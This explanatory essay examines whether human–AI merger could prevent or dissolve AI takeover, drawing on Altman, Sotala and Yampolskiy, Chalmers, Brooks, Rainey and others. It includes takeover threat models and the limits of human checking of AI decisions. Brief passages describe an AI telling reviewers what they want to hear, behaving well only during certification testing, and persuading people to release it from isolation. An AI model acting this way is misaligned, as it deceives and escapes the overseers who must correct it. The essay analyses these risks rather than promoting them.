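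Altman assumes that conflict comes from having two sides. But members of one species fight each other too, and members of a team need good values as well as a connection to care about one another. He also uses "merge" to cover anything from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Such a friendship is easy to arrange, but it leaves two separate agents, one of which may be far more capable than the other.

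Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed these proposals and many other responses to the danger. Some writers wanted to replace body parts gradually with machinery, and one wanted to link an AGI directly to a brain so that the two became a single entity. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought uploading, another name for brain emulation, was the most promising, because in any other merger the slow biological part would hold back the rest. They listed merging with machines among the best medium-term responses. They thought uploading might allow more time to develop safe AGI, but probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because AGI would eventually outpace the uploads.

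Merging with machines could prevent a takeover only if it happened in time. The human part would also have to remain useful and stay in charge, and enough people would have to merge.

### Would merger arrive in time?

Altman wrote in 2017 that most guesses for when humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. Nearly every current forecast for advanced AI falls in the same period, so the guesses don't show which would come first.

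More specific estimates are less encouraging. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implies superintelligence in about 2030, and Eli Lifland's implies the mid-2030s. The AI Impacts survey gives a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimate that AGI will arrive in 2050, if it arrives this century. The table shows which of these four dates would leave time for each technology.

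| Technology | Estimated date | AI forecasts that would leave time |
|---|---|---|
| Solid results from an ultrasound interface | After about 2036 | AI Impacts, Forecasting Research Institute |
| First human emulation, on Schons's optimistic estimate | Late 2040s | Forecasting Research Institute, narrowly |
| First researchers from embryos selected in 2027 | About 2050 | None |
| First human emulation, with Schons's margin of error | Late 2060s to late 2090s | None |

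The table's assumptions favor merger. An early interface might help only patients, embryo selection would add only a few IQ points, and the first emulation would be a single, very expensive generic human.

The best reply is that AGI may come later than these median dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply roughly a 60% chance that its panel will not have agreed by 2050 that AGI exists. If progress is that slow, an interface or an emulation could well come first. A takeover might also happen long after AGI, especially if people lose control gradually, which would leave more time to merge.

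Advanced AI could speed up brain research too, but people would then depend on the same AI they were trying to protect themselves from. Some of the work also can't go much faster, because researchers have to wait to see whether an implant causes harm. Neuralink's first trial follows each participant for a year to check for this.

Sotala and Yampolskiy report two analogies about whether it is easier to build AI or to upgrade or copy a human mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared building AI to working out the principles of flight and then building a Boeing 747. He compared upgrading a human mind to enlarging a living bird until it could carry passengers, while keeping it healthy. The 2nd analogy is that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. So far the evidence favours Yudkowsky, because developers have built machines that do a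 great deal of intellectual work without copying a brain, while nobody has convincingly emulated a worm.

### How much a human part slows the whole

Suppose a project would take one person a year. A share *h* of the work needs human thought, and a machine does the rest *s* times as fast as a person would. The project then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* years, so

```
speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)
```

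As the machine gets faster, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/*h* but never exceeds it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied similar reasoning to computers with many processors.

| Share of work at human speed | Machine 10 times as fast | Machine 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
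| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| None | 10 times | 1,000 times | No limit |

If an AI works a thousand times as fast as a person, a person merged with a machine could reach half that speed only by leaving about 99.9% of the work to the machine. In a task that takes an unaided person eight hours, that leaves about 29 seconds of human thought. Someone could approve a plan in that time, but could hardly understand it.

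AI agents at Anthropic reportedly spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without that wait, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. A faster connection to the brain would remove only the delay from typing and reading, because people would still need time to decide.

Defenders of merging can reply that an AI working alone also has to wait for some things. Suppose laboratory experiments that nobody can speed up take 10% of a project's time. The AI alone can then speed the project up at most tenfold. If human thought takes another 10%, a merged person can still speed it up as much as fivefold, so the AI is only twice as fast. Merged people might therefore compete well at building factories or testing drugs. They would do much worse at cyberattacks or at AI research that needs few experiments, because the AI has little to wait for in those tasks.

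Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, goes further. He thinks people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run. In one method he describes, tiny devices enter the brain, and each learns to imitate a single neuron and then replaces it, until a computer does all the thinking. No such devices exist. Someone who completed the process would be an emulation, so this kind of merger would require much of the same scientific progress as emulation.

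Merging without giving up the biological core may achieve little in the long run. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that a computer's share of a combined mind would be so much larger that the result would barely differ from a pure AGI. Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers, but he has made the same argument and thought the connection would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the result depends on what people add. An extension that was built like the brain and gradually became part of it might leave someone roughly human and preserve their values. However, such an extension might not be fast enough to compete.

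Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue that even full uploads could fall behind, because evolution didn't make brains easy to modify, whereas engineers need to be able to modify their own software. This argument is weaker now than in 2015, because they had conventionally programmed AGI in mind, and today's developers don't understand their neural networks well enough to edit them at will. But developers can retrain a network or replace it with a better design, and an upload who wanted to remain the same person couldn't change themselves nearly that much.

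### Chess teams and laboratory experiments

A slow human part might still be worth having if it made much better decisions. Chess provided an early test. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer during the game. Kasparov played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), the idea was to show that a human guiding a computer was stronger than either alone.

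For some years, teams of a human and a computer, called centaurs, beat computers playing chess alone. But Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human usually chose which program to follow when several gave conflicting advice, rather than adding chess judgement. The programs then became so strong that this stopped helping. Choosing between them later became useful again because the leading programs now work on different principles, but another program makes the choice.

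Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence of how long people will be useful in politics or science. But in chess a machine took over the supervising too, which is a reason to doubt that people will keep the job of supervising machines once machines do the rest of the work.

Experiments on other tasks had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In two of the tasks it discusses, researchers used the same experimental design and equally accurate AI.

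| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were better than the AI at identifying birds also seemed to know when to trust it, so together they did better than either alone. When people who were bad at spotting fake reviews worked with an AI, they overruled it at the wrong times, so together they did worse than the AI alone.

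Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the experiments. When people were better than the AI, the combination's average score beat that of people alone by 0.46 times the typical spread of scores, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 times that spread. If this pattern continues, human involvement will make results worse than AI alone on more and more tasks as AI improves.

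These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer ones haven't changed the result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against a person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

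The −0.35 figure is less certain than the one above it, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models might make the shortfall larger, since people do less well in combination when the AI is stronger.

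*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways a person can make a stronger AI's results worse. People accept wrong answers from a system that seems authoritative, reject right answers they don't understand, and interfere with work the AI already does better. They also become less vigilant after seeing many correct answers. This could be a serious problem in a merger meant to last for decades, because the user might have seen millions of correct answers before the first dangerous one.

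Defenders of merger can fairly object that these experiments didn't test it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of the work, although other features of those experiments might explain the difference. A merged person could divide the work this way and would have years to learn when to trust the machine. But if each part of the work goes to whichever of the two does it better, the person's share will shrink as the AI improves.

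The experiments also measured performance, not safety. A person who makes a system slightly less accurate may be well worth including if they can stop it from doing something terrible. This only works if competitors accept the same loss of accuracy and the person can recognise when to step in.

### Who controls a merged system

Connecting a brain to an AI changes how the two communicate without changing the AI's goals. If training has given an AI the wrong goals, an implant lets it pursue them with better access to a person. Cotra's imaginary AI, Alex, learned to tell its reviewers what they wanted to hear. It could learn to do the same with someone whose brain it could read, with much quicker feedback on what worked.

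Users could check what the AI does for them. Suppose it makes a million small decisions a day, and one in a thousand is harmful. If the user checks a thousand decisions at random and recognises nine in ten of the harmful ones, they will stop about one of the day's 1,000 harmful decisions. They could do much better by checking only important decisions, or by having software flag suspicious ones, but then they would need to trust the software. The limits of checking also make it hard for the human part to be both competitive and in charge, because the less work a person does, the faster the merged system runs and the less of its activity they can supervise.

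As evidence that the merger had begun, Altman wrote that our phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He also wrote that he had found the algorithms very hard to resist and had become badly addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. If this is an early merger, the machines have more influence over the person than the person has over them.

An implant could extend this influence. Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners, and that someone could hijack a brain-computer interface. They also ask how responsible a user would be for a harmful command that began as an automatic thought the user could barely control. Devices that write to the brain might influence what people want as well as what they know, since doctors have already used ultrasound to reduce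 addicts' cravings. Erler and Müller suggest security standards and certification. These would help against careless or dishonest manufacturers, but a capable AI could still be certified if it behaved well only during testing.

People could lose control even if nobody manipulated them. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Nick Bostrom's worry that people might hand over many of their skills to external modules, some of which would change their values. If those modules made their users more productive, people who refused them would lose out in business and politics. Each user might have a good reason to accept the next module, but after enough modules, little might remain of what that person originally cared about.

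People could avoid a struggle for control by adding only tools that have no aims of their own, such as a better memory or a built-in calculator, since these can't take over their user. But they would still have to do their own planning at human speed, so they would gain much less than someone who merged with a capable AI, and a rival AI could plan much faster.

The strongest reply is to merge only with AI that developers have already made safe. People could then direct it more precisely and might keep some of the economic and political influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. But the AI would have to be safe before the merger, so merging can't replace alignment, though it could contribute to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that an AI might learn human values directly from an uploaded brain, while the uploaded person corrected its mistakes. Developers would first have to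 emulate a person, and then decide which of that person's values to copy, since people can be spiteful and prejudiced.

### People and machines that stay separate

About a hundred people had implanted interfaces in October 2026. Even if that number doubled every year, it would take a little over 23 years to reach a billion, and most people would still not have one. Many couldn't afford the operation or would be too ill for it. Others would refuse it, probably including anyone who agrees with Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, which objects that the outcome Altman considers good would itself mean the disappearance of humanity.

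Some people might have to merge with machines against their will. Erler and Müller point out that soldiers would find it harder to refuse a risky device because they have to obey orders, and that employers could pressure staff to wear less invasive ones. This would increase the number of merged people, but people who joined under orders wouldn't form the kind of team Altman hoped for.

How many people need to merge depends on how merger is supposed to prevent a takeover. If merged people are meant to police dangerous AI, a fairly small group might be enough. If merger is meant to end the conflict by leaving only one side, as Altman proposed, then nearly everyone has to join, and so does every powerful AI. A single company could spoil the plan by building an AI with no human part, and it would have a strong incentive to do so because that AI would be faster. Merger would therefore depend on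 strict limits on independent AI, as the plans for emulation and genetic enhancement do.

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposed that before each improvement to itself, an AI should have to raise all humans to the level of intelligence it was about to reach and confirm with a test that they were equal. Everyone would become superintelligent by today's standards, but not compared with one another.

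Cortese acknowledges that people would find it much harder to change themselves than the AI would. An AI can rewrite a file, whereas a person needs some physical technology to alter their neurons. Altering too many at once might break the continuity between the person's past and future selves. The AI would have to wait while billions of people changed slowly enough to remain themselves, and any AI that didn't have to wait would overtake it.

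The plan also needs an AI that keeps following the rule as it becomes more intelligent, which is a large part of the alignment problem that Cortese hoped to avoid. He argues that it's unethical to fix an AI's values or to let any one agent decide humanity's fate. But his plan permanently fixes one of the AI's goals, and it doesn't clearly provide for people who want to keep their current brains.

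Merged humans might also take over. Altman's argument about two species applies equally to merged and unmerged humans, since both might want to run the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest uploading a group of researchers and running them very fast, so that they have extra time to make AI safe before anyone else catches up. They warn that such a group could have tremendous power and would need to be extremely trustworthy. Even at five times human speed, roughly the limit of present hardware, a two-year lead would give the group ten years of thinking time.

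Merged people would at least begin with human values and have parents, children and friends among the unmerged, which is an advantage over an AI whose goals nobody understands. But people with ordinary human values and families have seized power many times. Their subjects could usually expect them to grow old and die, whereas an uploaded ruler might live indefinitely.

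## Whether the question could become obsolete

Long before his essay on bad predictions, Brooks dismissed takeover fears for a different reason. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) recalled that reporters always asked him whether clever robots would one day find people useless and take over. He had decided they never would, because there would be no purely human "us" left to take over from.

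Brooks agreed with Kurzweil that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades, so he wasn't assuming that robots would stay stupid (Kurzweil, 2002, *Review of Flesh and Machines*). In *Flesh and Machines*, he expected people to redesign their bodies as freely as they redesign machines. "We will be taking over from ourselves," he wrote, in a passage that appears in Stanford University's *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*.

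### Robot-people and pure robots

In 2000 Brooks cited thousands of people with cochlear implants, the first trials of retinal chips in blind people, and a colleague who had lost both legs and walked around his laboratory on prototype robotic legs. From these he predicted that examiners would "fairly soon" have to stop children switching on neural Internet implants during the SAT, an American college entrance test. He thought a child might need such an implant to have any chance in the test not long after that.

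Twenty-six years later, more than a million people have received cochlear implants, so he was right that people would accept electronics wired to their nerves. But these implants restore an ability rather than add a new one. Nobody sells a neural Internet connection, and only about a hundred people have received the brain-computer interfaces now in trials. Second Sight sold a retinal implant to about 350 people, then stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt, which left some users with implants that nobody would repair.

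This is a failure of timing, and Brooks gave no date for the complete merger. A bigger problem is that two of his arguments conflict. He begins his essay by saying there will be no "us" for robots to take over from, but ends it by saying that "we (the robot-people)" will stay a step ahead of "them (the pure robots)". If people have to stay ahead of pure robots, there are still two sides, and the robots could catch up. The second argument is a version of the hope that merger would protect people, and it fails if the machines improve faster than the people do.

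### Tools as part of the mind

Examiners do ban devices with Internet connections, but the devices are phones and watches. Some philosophers would say that Brooks's prediction has come true without surgery. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents are among his beliefs.

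They didn't count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always carries it, can consult it easily, and trusts what he reads without checking. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark argued that human brains are unusually good at incorporating tools such as writing into their thinking, and that people have therefore been merging with technology for as long as humans have existed.

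Critics reply that a tool can affect thinking without being part of it. That dispute makes little difference to takeover scenarios. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, anyone who steals it has damaged his mind, and anyone who changes the address in it has planted a false belief. A phone is more exposed than a notebook, because its manufacturer can change the software overnight. If a person's mind extends into an AI assistant, whoever controls the assistant controls part of that person's mind.

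Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, an assistant counts as part of someone's mind only if they trust it more or less automatically, so a person who merges more closely with an assistant checks its answers less. Someone who checks every answer carefully keeps more control, but by these standards has merged less.

### Becoming one evolutionary individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in 2025 whether humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they had in mind something like the union of two ancient microbes that produced the complex cells in animals and plants. This is a much stronger claim than saying that people depend on their tools.

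Biologists call the formation of such a unit a transition in individuality. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells formed bodies. Afterwards the parts no longer reproduced independently, and natural selection acted on the whole. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) sets out the conditions a union of humans and AI would have to meet. The combinations must vary, reproduce as combinations, and have offspring that resemble them. Some must also leave more offspring than others because of how the human and the AI work together.

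Suppose half the families in a country use assistant A and raise 2.2 children on average, while the other half use assistant B and raise 1.8. If the children choose assistants without regard to what their parents used, each generation starts evenly divided again and the difference doesn't accumulate. If every child instead inherits a copy of the parents' assistant, selection acts on the human and the assistant as a pair, and families with A make up 55% of the next generation and 88% of the tenth (ignoring marriages between the two groups).

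Rainey's example is a society whose institutions give each child an AI system derived from those the parents used. He argues this wouldn't require any change to human DNA, only a stable rule about who inherits what. A tool that people buy, share and throw away doesn't qualify, however much it changes their lives. One huge AI system that everybody relies on could change which people do well, but it doesn't qualify either, because it persists without having offspring. AI systems that reproduced and evolved by themselves could also form a partnership with people, as the two microbes did.

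Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, called some transitions of this kind "imminently realizable" because a society could deliberately impose the inheritance rule. That might be quick, but selection would then take human generations to work. Ten generations take about 250 years, while most takeover forecasts are for this century.

The Max Planck Institute lists early signs of a transition, such as AI systems influencing whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions. These signs show that AI could affect who has children, but not that children inherit a particular AI from their parents. Without that inheritance, even widespread use of AI would not create a new individual.

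Businesses might reach this point sooner than families. Companies now compete but don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that a company could encode its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, copy the system elsewhere and recruit new staff around it. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition would favour whichever kind produced the most successful copies. He expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

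Becoming part of a new individual would therefore not protect people from losing control. When the two microbes joined, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey and Hochberg imagine AI as the information hub and people as the source of reproduction and energy, which puts people in the position of the mitochondria. Rainey adds that it wouldn't matter that people had created the AI, because selection would act on the combined individual regardless of where its parts came from.

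Hochberg says that such a change needn't be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more stable forms of organisation. But that stability belongs to the whole, and people, unlike mitochondria, have plans of their own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, notes that an evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. An ant colony, for instance, reproduces as a unit although each ant has its own brain. People inside a human–AI individual could therefore still have their own wishes but be unable to act on them.

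### What would remain of the question

These three claims about merger have different implications for control. Chalmers sees four possibilities for people once machines exceed them.

| Outcome | What happens to people | What happens to the takeover question |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left | If AI systems caused it, they took over |
| Isolation | People and AI have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world | It stays open, because the separation could end |
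| Inferiority | People share a world with AI as its lesser members | It depends on whether people agreed to this and can still change it |
| Integration | People become superintelligent themselves | It may dissolve, if everyone can integrate on similar terms |

Chalmers prefers integration. He thinks living as inferiors to machines would make human lives much less significant, and may be unworkable because the machines would think so much faster. He also doubts that people could keep a superintelligence isolated in a virtual world. Even watching it would let some information out, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could probably persuade someone to release it.

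Some people could integrate with machines while others lived as their inferiors, although Brooks writes about "our place" in that world as if everyone would share the same one. He expected different cultures to accept the new technologies at different rates, just as organ transplants were routine in the United States in 2000 but unacceptable in Japan. By his own account, unmodified people would be around for a long time, and somebody could still take over from them.

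The timing of integration matters too. People might enhance themselves before anyone builds a superintelligence, but Chalmers also allows that machines might come first and then enhance people because their designers had made them value doing so. In that case, people would already depend on the machines' goodwill, so integration could make the question of takeover obsolete only if the machines had not already taken over.

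Suppose a country of 50 million people reaches the stage Brooks described. Five million have brain implants, 40 million let AI assistants do much of their thinking, and the rest use neither. Nobody can say exactly where the human part of the population ends. Three AI systems run the country's payments and power grid and write the updates for nearly every implant and assistant. They can cut off anyone's money or change what anyone's assistant recommends, and no person or group can overrule them or switch them off.

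Most people in that country have lost control of their future, however much of their thinking runs on machines. You could establish this by finding out who can change the systems, who can refuse an update, and what happens to someone who objects, without deciding who counts as human. The same mixture of people and machines would be much less worrying if a parliament had real power over the three systems.

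*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes a process that could lead there. Estep argues that today's language models have no ultimate goal, but that the people who run them protect them, improve them and gather resources for them anyway. These people also hand over more and more decisions, until control may pass to AI entirely. Estep regards language models as an early human–AI merger because they learned from human writing and absorbed human values from it. He recommends further merger as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. His account shows that people can merge with AI in this sense and still lose control of it.

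Merger could undermine one part of the question, though, because a takeover has to happen against human wishes. If implants or assistants gradually changed what people wanted, machines could end up in complete control with everyone's approval. Whether that was a takeover would depend on whether we judged it by people's wishes before or after the change. This is the most serious case in which the question loses its meaning, and it gives us little reason to stop worrying.

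### Would the merged people still be us?

Brooks's argument also assumes that people would survive merging with machines. If replacing someone's brain with machinery kills them, anyone who merges completely will die and something else will take their place.

Chalmers asks separately whether the resulting system would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. For the first question, he supposes that engineers replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that they are conscious. Chalmers finds it very implausible that replacing a single neuron would suddenly end a full mental life. He finds it just as implausible that consciousness would fade, because the person might then see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. He concludes that consciousness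 would probably remain throughout.

To argue that the person survives as well, Chalmers imagines engineers replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in the first month. If he survives each replacement, he survives all 100 of them, and by then his brain is entirely artificial. To deny this, you would have to name a month in which he died. Chalmers could then divide that month's work into smaller steps, until you had to say that replacing one neuron had killed Dave.

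You could answer that survival comes in degrees. If each month preserved 99% of whatever makes Dave the person he is, only about 37% would be left after 100 months (0.99<sup>100</sup>), so he would mostly have died even though no single month was fatal. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains is replaced over the years anyway, and we don't usually think this kills us.

Another case suggests that a person might not survive uploading. If a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts running a digital version, the original Dave is still there, so it seems natural to call the digital one a copy. But it's hard to see why destroying the original would turn that copy into Dave. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain all at once.

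The philosopher Susan Schneider is more doubtful. In *Artificial You* (2019) she argues that we don't know whether microchips can support consciousness. Chalmers's argument applies to perfect replacements for neurons, which engineers may never be able to make. The chips they do make might work well enough to sell without fully supporting consciousness. She suggests testing this by gradually replacing small parts of the brain in patients who need it and asking whether any part of their experience has gone missing. If a patient noticed a loss, that would be evidence that the chips fall short. If nobody did, the chips might be fine, or they might have changed both patients' experience and what they said about it.

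Her other doubt is whether a person would survive enhancement. Many supporters of merger think a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, which could continue in a different material. Schneider asks how much of the pattern can change before the person is gone, and argues that nobody has given a principled answer. Chalmers thinks someone could survive even a complete overhaul if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage.

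Schneider's second doubt matters more for takeover. The argument about Dave is strongest when every replacement does exactly what the old part did, which leaves him no more intelligent than before. To keep up with a superintelligence, he would need a mind that works very differently, and the case for his survival is weakest when his mind changes that much.

In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% thought that someone whose body was destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere from new matter would survive, and 31% thought they would die. David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers directly about uploading in a 2020 survey, and about 54% chose death and 27% survival. Neither question was about gradual replacement. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who seem perfectly normal, most will stop doubting that those friends and relatives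 survived. He is probably right, but people would stop doubting it whether or not it was true.

### Machines as our children

Other writers accept that machines will replace us but deny that this would be a defeat. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*). He did not regard this future as oblivion. In a 1995 Wired interview that Elon University has catalogued, he said that people could change themselves to suit new conditions and also build "robot children".

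Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, combined this idea with merger. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) expected people to improve their brains and eventually replace them entirely. Quotewise's *Will robots inherit the earth?* quotes his answer to the title's question as "Yes, but they will be our children." In Minsky's account, some of these robots would once have been human, whereas Moravec's robot children could take over without any living person becoming one of them.

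The best argument for this view is that parents don't usually think their children have defeated them by outliving them and running the world differently. If future machines have richer lives than ours, favouring humans because of what they are made of looks like a prejudice. In 2015, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring people to digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human.

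Scott Alexander recounts the quarrel in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) and says he could side with either man, depending on the future. In one future, machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, a machine with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He thinks the default lies somewhere in between.

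Before accepting machines as successors, Alexander would want to know whether they were conscious, were separate individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. A machine might study physics in pursuit of any goal, but a taste for music may be an accident of how human brains work, and training that optimizes only for some other purpose could remove it. He also doubts that merging with machines would settle the matter, because people have never merged with their tools by default. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, for example, but he thinks that would be a terrible idea.

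Even if machines met all these conditions, Alexander would still object to their replacing us by force. If a fleet of conscious, artistic aliens more advanced than we are were coming to kill us and take the Earth, nearly everyone would want to stop them, and he doesn't think this would make us prejudiced. People have a right to life, liberty and property, and a species that ignores those rights isn't as superior as it supposes. He would be most willing to accept successors who didn't replace us by force.

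Moravec's supporters can reply that the machines would be our children rather than invaders, and that people might dwindle peacefully over centuries while the machines flourished. Alexander could accept some versions of that future, but Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, could not. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he holds as a basic principle that whether a future matters morally depends on whether we can recognise it as human. He argues that as future civilisations move further from present humans, we lose the ability to judge whether they are good or bad.

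Hoel's principle explains why many people would dislike even a peaceful succession, but he offers it as an axiom, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share it. It may also rule out too much. Alexander observes that a caveman wouldn't have understood James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and few of us would take that as a sign that literature went wrong.

The comparison with children is weaker on the most important point, which is knowing what the successor would value. Parents have a fair idea of what their children will be like, because children inherit human nature and grow up among people, but nobody can yet say what a superintelligence would care about. Building a worthy successor would mean solving much the same problem as building a safe servant, as Alexander also concludes. If machines took control against people's wishes, that would still be a takeover, though calling them our children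 would change how we felt about it.

### Other ways the question could lapse

The question would also lapse if AI never became capable enough to take control. According to Kurzweil, Brooks suspects that living things depend on an undiscovered principle, which Brooks calls "the juice". If machines need it and nobody ever finds it, they might remain useful tools. A ban, or a disaster that destroyed the ability to build advanced computers, would have the same effect, but only if it lasted. A ban that collapsed after fifty years would only have postponed the danger.

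Reliable alignment would also remove the danger, because machines that might be able to take over wouldn't want to. Chalmers considers whether this could happen without anyone arranging it. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, so if intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligence might be morally better than we are. David Hume thought that reason can't determine anyone's goals, in which case a machine could be brilliant and care only about paperclips. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. It would be reckless to rely on Kant being right, since a single powerful machine that was rational but not moral could be enough for a takeover.

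If AI remained limited or was aligned, the question would still be meaningful, and the answer would be reassuring. People could still ask whether machines were able to take control, or whether they would try, and look for evidence. A complete merger might leave nobody able to ask the question in its present form. Even then, some people could hold power over everyone else, and those without it would need to know how to get it back, whatever they called the people or machines that had taken it.
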